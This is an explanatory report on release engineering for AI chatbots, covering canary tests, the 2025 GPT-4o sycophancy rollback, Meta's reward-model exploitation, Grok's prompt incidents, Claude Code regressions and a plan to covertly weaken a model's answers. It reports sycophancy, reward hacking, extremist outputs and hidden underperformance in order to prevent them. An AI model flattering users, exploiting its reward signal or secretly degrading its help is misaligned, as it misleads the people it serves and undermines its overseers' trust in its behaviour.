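The team first sends one group of users, the canary, to the new version and keeps another, the control, on the old one. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a release tool that Netflix and Google built, recommends comparing the canary with a baseline, a fresh copy of the old version, instead of the production servers. A server that has run for weeks has stored many results in memory, so a newly started one can look slow beside it even if the code is identical.

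The two versions have to run at the same time. Google warns against replacing the old version and comparing the service before and after, because time is one of the biggest sources of change. Students use a chatbot less at weekends, for example, so a model released on a Friday might seem to refuse fewer homework questions.

Next, the team chooses its metrics, before it has any results. Google suggests a dozen at most, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. Each metric needs a margin, the largest decline the team will accept. Too loose a margin lets bad releases pass, but too strict a margin fails good ones, and engineers start to ignore the canary. A metric's averaging period shouldn't be longer than the canary, since an hourly error count for a 30-minute canary would include errors from before it started.

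The team can then advance the release, hold it at the same stage to collect more data, or revert to the old version. Suppose the old model refuses 2% of ordinary requests, the margin is 0.2 percentage points and each group receives 100,000 such requests. The decision depends on the 95% confidence interval for the increase:

| Refusal rate of the new model | Plausible increase, in percentage points | Decision |
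|---|---|---|
| 2.05% | −0.07 to 0.17 | Advance, since even the highest plausible increase is within the margin |
| 2.15% | 0.03 to 0.27 | Hold, since the increase could be on either side of the margin |
| 2.40% | 0.27 to 0.53 | Revert, since even the lowest plausible increase is beyond the margin |

Software can apply such rules. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* describes a tool that runs statistical tests on each metric, combines the results into one score, then promotes the release, fails it or passes the decision to a person. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze runs canaries through Spinnaker and estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all its incidents.

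Google notes that one version's response can change what a person sends next in a conversation, so if the next request goes to the other version, the two groups contaminate each other. Assigning whole users to a version, as in the rollout plan, mostly solves this. The team can also use traffic teeing, which copies live requests to the new version so that developers can grade its answers without showing them to users. But this only tests the new model on conversations that the old model has shaped, and an agent that handles a copied request could send the same email twice.

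### How much traffic a comparison needs

Let $p_1$ be the old version's failure rate and $p_2$ the rate that the team wants to be able to detect. Each group then needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

requests. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. To detect a doubling, set $p_1 = p$ and $p_2 = 2p$. When $p$ is small, the bracket is close to $3p$ and the denominator is $p^2$, so

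$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times 3p}{p^2} \approx \frac{23.5}{p}$$

The table below applies this to the chatbot with 12 billion requests a week and 1% of traffic in the canary, and to a small service with a million requests a day and 5% in the canary.

| Old failure rate | Requests needed in each group | Time for the large chatbot | Time for the small service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,350 | 12 seconds | About an hour |
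| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 20 minutes | 5 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 23.5 million | 33 hours | 15 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 235 million | 2 weeks | 13 years |

To detect a doubling, the canary needs at most a third fewer requests, about $15.7/p$, if the control group is much larger than the canary. The size of the change matters much more. Detecting a tenfold rise takes only about $1.1/p$ requests, though the formula is rough when so few failures are expected. Detecting a 10% rise takes about $1{,}650/p$, seventy times as many as detecting a doubling with equal groups.

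These are minimum figures. One person's requests tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number from different people. If each user sends ten requests and the correlation between them is 0.1, the team needs 1.9 times as many requests. Testing a dozen metrics also raises the chance of a false alarm, as running many tests does at a release gate. Dividing the 5% false alarm rate among the twelve metrics corrects for this but takes about 75% more traffic. Checking the results ten times at even intervals and stopping at the first significant difference raises a 5% false alarm rate to about 19%.

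### What a canary can catch

A canary can catch common faults that a program can count, such as crashes, error codes, slow first tokens and broken formatting. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes several faults of this kind in Meta's social chatbots, including models that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit or answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. Even a short test would reveal such faults if the team measured them.

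A team with a good grader can also detect moderate changes in quality. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92% takes about 1,100 graded answers in each group. Canaries at Anthropic have missed some faults, but for reasons other than sample size.

Most services have too little traffic to detect an increase in rare, severe failures. Even the large chatbot would need two weeks with a 1% canary to detect a doubling from 1 in 10 million, which would add 1,200 severe failures a week after full release. The table also assumes that the team recognizes every failure. If the team can grade only 100,000 answers from each group, it can't reliably detect a doubling in the rate of any failure rarer than about 1 in 4,300, no matter how much traffic the service has.

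Some failures, such as wrong advice, also become known only later. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested canaries on models that make predictions from changing data, where the correct answers arrive after a delay. The canary can compare versions only on data whose answers are already known. When retraining was counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the net result on 11 of 13 data streams, partly because a canary delays good updates along with bad ones. However, the calculation treats all errors as equally serious, while a chatbot developer uses a canary mainly because some errors are much worse than others.

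### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI trained each update first on examples of ideal responses, then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model answered prompts, several reward signals scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measured qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked an answer, and their relative weights shaped how the model behaved.

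For the April update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

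ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on the responses people chose in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Versions that relied heavily on this data hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept using the data, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

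Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. Engineers had made many candidates for a ChatGPT update, and OpenAI A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores on some users. Users preferred the answers of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

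The offline evaluations had generally looked good too, but none that OpenAI used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

The only warning came from the hands-on trials. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. One member told the reporters that it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

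Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, at least some staff had identified the problem before the launch.

OpenAI launched a GPT‑4o update that had good test scores and a favorable A/B test, despite doubts from a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on April 24 and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

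Complaints began almost immediately. One user jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including that the model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that all users were back on an older version by late Tuesday.

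That older version, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had said "the last couple of" updates, including GG, made the model too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding.

### Why the test favored the fault

OpenAI's A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. OpenAI had also trained the updated model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so the test partly measured what the training had optimized. Training can raise ratings by making answers more useful or more flattering, and the test counted both as improvements.

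For example, suppose that in 10% of rated conversations the user is mistaken about something. The old model corrects these users and gets a thumbs-up from 50% of them, while the new model agrees with them and gets a thumbs-up from 80%. In the other conversations, both models get a thumbs-up 70% of the time. The overall rate rises from 68% to 71%, although the new model is worse. With 100,000 ratings in each group, the margin of error is only about 0.4 points, so the team can be very confident that the new model is more popular, and a larger test would only make them more confident.

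Aggregate numbers may also have hidden what users noticed after the launch. In a small test, each person sees only their own conversations and may not know the model has changed. Once everyone had the new version, users could compare absurd replies in public and see a pattern.

The required test size was not necessarily an obstacle either. Later in 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. By the formula above, a test could detect a doubling of the psychosis or mania rate with about 34,000 users in each group, and a doubling of the attachment rate with about 16,000. A large chatbot easily has enough users for such tests, and reviewers could recheck the cases that a grader flags. But in the spring of 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was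 not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

### Studies of approval and agreement

Whether people generally prefer flattery is less clear than the GPT-4o episode suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgments in which people had chosen between AI responses. They used a grader that checks whether the user's claim deserves agreement before it judges how far the response agrees. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable:

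| Collection | Who judged | All claims | Invalid claims about morality or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public site | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and ties were the most common outcome. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with correct factual claims. But in Chatbot Arena, the most similar of the three to an A/B test on a live chatbot, users clearly favored agreement with invalid moral claims. The preference also grew with the stakes, from 7.8% for low-stakes claims to 16.3% for high-stakes ones. An average over all conversations could therefore look harmless even if a model had learned to agree with people about the quarrels and decisions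 where they most needed an objection.

These judgments came from existing data, so the study doesn't show what happens when a company releases a model because users prefer it. Nie and colleagues look more closely at that practice at Meta, which tested eight new versions of its social chat model on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between July 2024 and April 2025. Each test lasted seven days and typically gave 10% of traffic to each version. Meta judged success by how regularly and how much people used the chatbot, and seven of the eight versions improved on the one before. The best raised the amount of use by 19.4%.

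The team also tracked other qualities, including false refusals, preachiness and emoji use, but its published list has no metric for sycophancy. Over 15 versions, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which the paper presents as an improvement. More cheerful answers aren't necessarily sycophantic, particularly in an app for chatting with fictional characters, but the published metrics can't show whether these were.

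Version 12 of Meta's chatbot failed its live test. Meta trains its models using reward models, which predict the responses people will prefer. The reward model based on user conversations rated version 12's responses above the old ones 70.7% of the time, but the one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, regular use barely changed and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and it now aims to keep such win rates below 65%. The live test caught the problem because engagement fell. If the same kind of error had made the chatbot more flattering and engagement had risen, the version would have passed.

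### Measures that do not depend on approval

The most direct fix is to add a metric that a flattering answer cannot improve. One candidate is the grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built, which agreed with the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. If it is right 92% of the time on both good and bad answers, a canary needs about 7,900 graded claims in each group to detect a rise in inappropriate agreement from 10% to 12%, compared with about 3,800 for a perfect grader. That is feasible for most chatbots.

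Replacing user ratings with an AI judge doesn't automatically solve the problem, because a judge can also penalize disagreement. In another experiment, the same researchers trained a small model with judges instructed to reward values such as supportiveness and empathy, selected as likely to encourage sycophancy. Models trained to emphasize these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than those trained to suppress them.

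The canary also has to include the features that affect how readily the model agrees with users. Across 14 models, adding a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. OpenAI had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that it did so broadly. A team should therefore compare versions separately for users with memory turned on.

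OpenAI still uses user preferences in training. When it introduced GPT-5, it said that the router, which chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, learns from preference rates and measured correctness. A canary could also treat approval as one metric among several, with a rule that higher approval can't make up for a rise in inappropriate agreement.

### Longer comparisons

After the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Some effects of a change take time to appear. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. The new system increased return visits within seven days more than same-day ones. A developer can run a similar test by keeping a small control group on the old model for some weeks after everyone else has moved.

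But a longer test would still measure whether users approve of a model. People were already more likely to return to HH daily, and some remained devoted to GPT-4o long afterward. OpenAI said it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, and Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day. Some of them argued that its successor, which had more safeguards against unhealthy attachment, didn't understand them as well.

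Heavy use can be a warning sign. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT researchers, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm, since lonely people may use it more, but it makes usage a poor substitute for asking people how they are doing. A longer comparison would be more informative if the team also surveyed users about loneliness, sleep or time with friends, and compared the heaviest users of each version separately.

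A new model can also be less sycophantic but less popular with users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophantic responses by more than two-thirds. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and felt they had lost a friend. In a canary judged only on user approval, GPT-5 might well have lost to GPT-4o despite being safer.

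### Counting single severe cases

Averages can also hide severe individual failures. Spinnaker's guidance warns that a large group of metrics can pass overall even if one of them fails. It recommends marking certain metrics as critical, so that failing any one of them fails the whole canary. An AI developer could do the same for severe cases, such as a model encouraging someone to stop taking prescribed medication.

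Suppose reviewers have found that the old version gives such an answer once in 10 million requests. If the canary has handled a million requests and the two versions are equally safe, there is about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case and about a 0.5% chance of two or more. One case is therefore a good reason to hold the release and read the conversation, and two are a good reason to revert. Detecting a doubling would still take 235 million requests in each group, but this rule can detect a large jump much earlier.

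The rule works only if reviewers look for these cases as thoroughly in the old version's traffic as in the canary's. If they examine the new model more closely, they will find more cases there even if the model's behavior hasn't changed. A classifier can pick out candidates from both groups, and reviewers can then judge them without knowing which version produced each.

### Giving testers a veto

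Testers who talk to a model at length can notice faults that nobody has a metric for yet. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals follows from this, but a veto isn't useful if testers object to almost every launch.

Suppose 10% of updates have a serious behavioral fault, and experienced testers object to 70% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. When they do object, the chance that the update is faulty is

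$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 44\%$$

If a flattering model is as likely as a good one to win the A/B test, a favorable result leaves the chance of a serious fault at 44%. If it is more likely to win, as the GPT-4o episode suggests, a favorable result raises that chance. Delaying an update by a week to investigate the objection does little harm compared with a 44% chance of releasing a serious fault to hundreds of millions of people.

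A workable veto would probably pause a release instead of blocking it permanently. Testers would submit the conversations that troubled them, and engineers would turn these into a test and run it on both versions. In April 2025, the Model Behavior team's complaint about extravagant praise could have become a sycophancy test within days. OpenAI could also check its current canary process by running HH through it. If HH would still pass, the metrics and margins need more work.

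People whose targets depend on the launch should not be able to lift the hold, because they have a strong reason to believe a favorable A/B test. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

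## Changing system prompts and feature flags

OpenAI first tried to fix GPT-4o's flattery by editing the system prompt. A developer can rewrite a prompt in minutes without training anything. Reliability engineers call this a configuration change. *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter of Google's SRE workbook, loosely defines configuration as an interface for changing a system's behavior. Engineers use configuration when rebuilding and reinstalling the software would take too long.

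Teams can change system prompts and feature flags faster than code. New code goes through a build, automatic tests and a staged rollout, while servers typically read prompts and flags from a shared source, so one edit can reach all of them within minutes. Teams often review these settings less strictly than code, partly because a setting usually selects among behaviors that engineers have already written and tested. A prompt edit lacks that protection, because it can contain any text, and nobody knows how the model will respond to new text until somebody tests it.

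Rickard's *Why Do Configuration Changes Cause Outages?* summarizes Google's advice to change settings gradually, make sure each change is safe to undo, and undo it automatically if something goes wrong. @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius* describes a system that applies each new configuration to the web servers in one randomly chosen region, compares their health with that of all the others, and rejects the change if any measure gets worse. Such a system would catch a prompt edit that made answers slow, but it would miss one that made them wrong unless its measures included graded answers.

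### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 began with a configuration file. CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon sensor, a program that watches computers for signs of attack, to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files that told the sensor which patterns to look for went out without these stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that such a file is configuration data and "not code". The company had not put these files through the same internal tests and reviews as its software, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

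The fault had been in the sensor since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of file had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. The automated test cases all had a wildcard there, and so did the first four files sent to customers. On July 19 a new file required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that validates these files expected 21 values, so it approved the file. Sensors then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

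CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it had already affected about 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the crashes would have been obvious almost immediately. CrowdStrike concluded that every such file needs a canary and a staged rollout.

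The four earlier files had given engineers confidence in the validator, although none had tested the faulty field. Prompt tests have a similar limit, because they cover only the situations someone thought to include. Pushing a bad prompt to everyone at once would also affect about 93 million requests in 78 minutes on the chatbot with 12 billion requests a week. Engineers can undo a prompt edit far more easily than they can revive a crashed computer, but they are less likely to notice the fault within 78 minutes, since the service keeps running normally.

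### Why tests missed the Claude Code faults

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the three changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 each got past the company's checks for a different reason.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to "high." It lowered the default to medium on March 4, after internal tests in which medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. A dialog box explained the change, but users soon complained. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a menu for choosing the effort level, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7. Anthropic had correctly predicted a small loss of quality from its tests but misjudged how much users would mind. A trial on a small share of users could have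 shown this.

The March 26 change to Claude Code was meant to reduce how much text the model had to process when a user returned to an idle conversation. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that on each turn Claude has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper. After a period without use, the cache drops the text, and the model has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ reported an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returning after an hour to a 900,000-token conversation could use up a significant share of their allowance with one message. Anthropic planned to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back.

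The bug repeated this deletion on every later turn, so a message sent in the middle of a task erased even the reasoning for that task, and Claude continued without a record of its plan. Each deletion also changed the stored text, so the cache no longer matched, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by staff. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

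The April 16 instruction limiting answer length was part of the preparation for Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers ran ablations only during the later investigation, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one on a wider set of tests. One of these tests showed the 3% drop.

Several weeks of testing could easily miss a real drop of that size. Suppose a test has 500 coding tasks and the new prompt lowers the true pass rate from 80% to 77%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so one run of each version would show a statistically significant drop only about one time in five. Detecting the drop four times in five would take about 2,900 tasks per version. A decline on one of many tests could also be chance. This one is more convincing because it appeared in both Opus 4.6 and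 Opus 4.7, although Anthropic gave no margins of error.

Anthropic then promised several controls:

| Promised control | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| More staff use the exact public version of Claude Code | The deletion bug, but only partly, since the display change hid it in public versions too |
| The tool that reviews code can read more of the related code | The deletion bug, which Opus 4.7 found in a retrospective test with this extra context and Opus 4.6 did not |
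| A broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change | The length limit |
| Continued ablations of prompt lines | The length limit |
| New tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes | The length limit |
| Changes meant for one model apply only to that model | The length limit, which also reached Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Soak periods, broader tests and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce intelligence | The lower reasoning effort and the length limit |

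The last promise depends on someone recognizing in advance that a change might reduce the model's intelligence. Deleting old reasoning looked like a pure efficiency gain, so the promise might not have covered it. A safer rule would require a gradual rollout for every change to the model's input.

InfoQ describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. Anthropic's explanation fits these symptoms, though it doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. A Reddit user also said that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The remaining text may have been a different instruction, but outsiders can't easily tell without a published prompt history.

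### Grok's three incidents in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes Grok's answers on the social network X, where anyone can see them. That made three failures of Grok's instructions in 2025 easy to observe, but most of what the public knows about their causes comes from xAI.

In February, users noticed that Grok 3's system prompt included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (VentureBeat). xAI removed it after people pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). He also said that code reviewers had missed the change (eWeek), so xAI already had some form of review.

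On May 14, Grok began inserting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed idea, into unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's performance. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat noted that the company did not name the person, publish the change or explain how it got past review. Grok's replies to users attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but those replies aren't evidence of who made it, because the model can repeat or invent an explanation.

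xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to have a team monitoring the answers around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, had unexpectedly brought back old instructions that it no longer used. xAI tested the instructions by ablation and identified three lines as the cause. They told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. When the post was extremist, Grok's reply tended to be extremist too.

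The update was live for 16 hours, so Grok stopped posting at about 3 p.m. on July 8. xAI said it had noticed the bad responses that morning, which means Grok kept posting for at least three hours afterward. Publishing the prompt file didn't prevent the failure, because other code could still add text to what the model received.

| Incident | xAI's explanation | What outsiders could check | What they could not check |
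|---|---|---|---|
| February | An employee added a line without asking | The line, and its removal | Who added it, and why reviewers missed it |
| May | Someone bypassed the review of prompt changes | Grok's replies about South Africa | The added text, its author and how it got past review |
| July | A code update revived old instructions | Grok's posts, and the new prompt that xAI published afterward | Whether the revived lines were the ones xAI listed, and whether they caused the posts |

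Even a complete prompt would not show everything that shapes a model's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that in April tests Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other control on the server. Normal variation in the answers could also explain part of the shift, and a prompt file on GitHub is not enough to tell these causes apart.

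### A procedure for prompt changes

These cases suggest a procedure with six steps:

1. **Put the text under version control.** This records who changed what, when and why. The record has to cover the complete text that reaches the model, including anything that other code adds, because that is where the July Grok instructions came from. Each answer's log can then include the version of the text behind it, so engineers can match a rise in complaints to a particular edit.

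2. **Require a second reviewer.** The deployment system should refuse any text that a second person hasn't approved, since a review that employees can bypass protects only against honest mistakes. One engineer can safely have the power to restore the last version that ran with the same model, because that text has already been in use.

3. **Remove lines one at a time.** A reviewer who reads "keep it engaging" is unlikely to predict praise for Hitler, so the team has to measure what each line does. Removing single lines can still mislead. If two lines both make the model too brief and either is enough, deleting one changes nothing. The team should therefore also compare the prompt with and without all of the new lines together. Anthropic's length limit did its damage in combination with other prompt changes.

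4. **Test every model that will receive the prompt.** An instruction that corrects one model's habit can harm another model that never had it.

5. **Limit the line to the intended model.** A feature flag can add the sentence only when the request goes to Opus 4.7, for example. Once the team retires that model or that instruction, it should delete the text and the flag, so that a later update can't switch them back on.

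6. **Release gradually.** The prompt goes through the same canary and staged rollout as a new model, with graded answers among the metrics.

Testing is the expensive part. Measuring the effect of each line in a 20-line prompt on three models, with 3,000 tasks per run, takes 189,000 tasks, including the runs with the full prompt. A team could limit this to new lines and a periodic check of the whole prompt. Running the same tasks on both versions also helps, because it removes some of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

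### Prompt edits as first aid

A slow procedure does harm of its own when the current model is behaving badly. Training takes far longer than editing a sentence, and users go on receiving bad answers in the meantime. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives some evidence that prompts work as a temporary repair. Before release, Anthropic's experts found that the underlying model sometimes suggested contested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker, and used diagnostic labels that the user had not mentioned. Anthropic added instructions about these behaviors to the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. The card compares Fable 5 with and without the full prompt:

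| Test of Fable 5 | Through the API, with no system prompt | On claude.ai, with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm that the model handled appropriately | 58% | 96% |
| Harmful single requests that it handled safely | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Harmless single requests that it refused | 0.01% | 0.49% |

The 58% has a margin of error of 14 points, which implies only about 50 test conversations, but the improvement is too large to be chance. The prompt also raised refusals of harmless requests from about one in 10,000 to one in 200. Even with the prompt, the model sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way of coping, and Anthropic is considering training to correct this.

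Fixing a system prompt also protects only the products that use that prompt. Companies that build on the API do not get claude.ai's instructions, so Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards. A small company may not know to do this, and its users could then be talking to the version that scored 58%.

xAI made similar repairs in mid-July 2025, when its new Grok 4 had two odd habits. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and when someone asked what it thought, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions. xAI added sentences telling it to form its own view and to distrust outside sources about its identity. Willison (2025) could link to the exact edits on GitHub, including a later addition of three words, "even when asked". Outsiders could therefore see what the repair was and test it themselves, which had not been possible in May.

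An urgent system prompt edit can skip the long tests, but it still needs a second reader, which takes minutes, and a canary, which can start collecting answers immediately for a popular chatbot. The edit should also have an expiry date, by which the team should either run the full tests and keep it or replace it with a change in training. Without a date, emergency edits pile up and interact, and people forget which problem each one was supposed to solve.

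### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Developers routinely switch behaviors on and off for some users, and A/B tests do this without telling people which version they have. In June 2026, Anthropic went further and planned to give certain users deliberately weaker answers without telling them. In the original system card for Fable 5, preserved in part by Willison (2026), the company said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models.

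These safeguards would not be visible, unlike Fable 5's safeguards for biology and other areas, which openly sent a blocked question to a less capable model. They would change the prompt, use steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction), or add a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

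Anthropic imposed the limits because it worried about speeding up competitors whose safeguards might be weaker, and because its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. In a statement that Willison quotes, it later said it hid the limits so it could release them sooner. It explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower, with few false positives.

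The reaction was harsh, including from people who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that critics also worried independent researchers would unknowingly measure the weakened version.

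Less than two months before the announcement, Anthropic had written in its account of the Claude Code problems, "We never intentionally degrade our models." The June plan was narrow, and Anthropic had disclosed it, though on page 13 of a 319-page document. But a customer who gets a poor answer already has to decide whether the question was unclear, the service has a fault or the model has reached its limits, and a hidden switch adds a possible cause that the customer can't test.

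Secrecy also makes each false positive more harmful. Suppose a student asks for help with a small training script and the classifier mistakes it for frontier work. If she can't see that the model has limited its help, she may spend days on bad code and blame herself instead of rephrasing the question or using another tool. A rival laboratory has the staff to discover the limit by comparing Fable's answers with those of other models. It is reasonable to keep the detection rules secret, as a bank does with its fraud checks, but that doesn't require hiding the result from the person affected.

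Anthropic dropped the hidden version late on the day after the release, saying that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers, a drawback of visibility that Anthropic had predicted. Companies that use the API now get a refusal with a stated category by default, so they can count refusals and decide where to send each request. They can also choose automatic switching.

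## Detecting a change in model behavior after release

Anthropic knew about the limits it planned to hide in Fable 5, but a developer can also make its model worse without noticing, because the usual monitoring of a web service may not show the fault.

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends building dashboards around four "golden signals". Packt's *Applying monitoring principles in SRE* defines them as latency (how long the system takes to respond), traffic (the load on it), errors (requests that fail completely or partly) and saturation (how much of its maximum load it is using). When a service that looks up prices breaks, at least one of these signals usually changes. A chatbot that starts giving wrong medicine doses still responds at normal speed and returns a success code, and its servers are no busier than before. Traffic may rise because people who get a bad answer ask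 again.

### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in the inference stack, which overlapped:

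| Fault | Start | Models affected | What went wrong | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to the wrong type of server | Fix deployed from September 4, reaching the last platform on September 18 |
| Output corruption | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Out-of-place tokens appeared, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code | August 28 for the Opus models, September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
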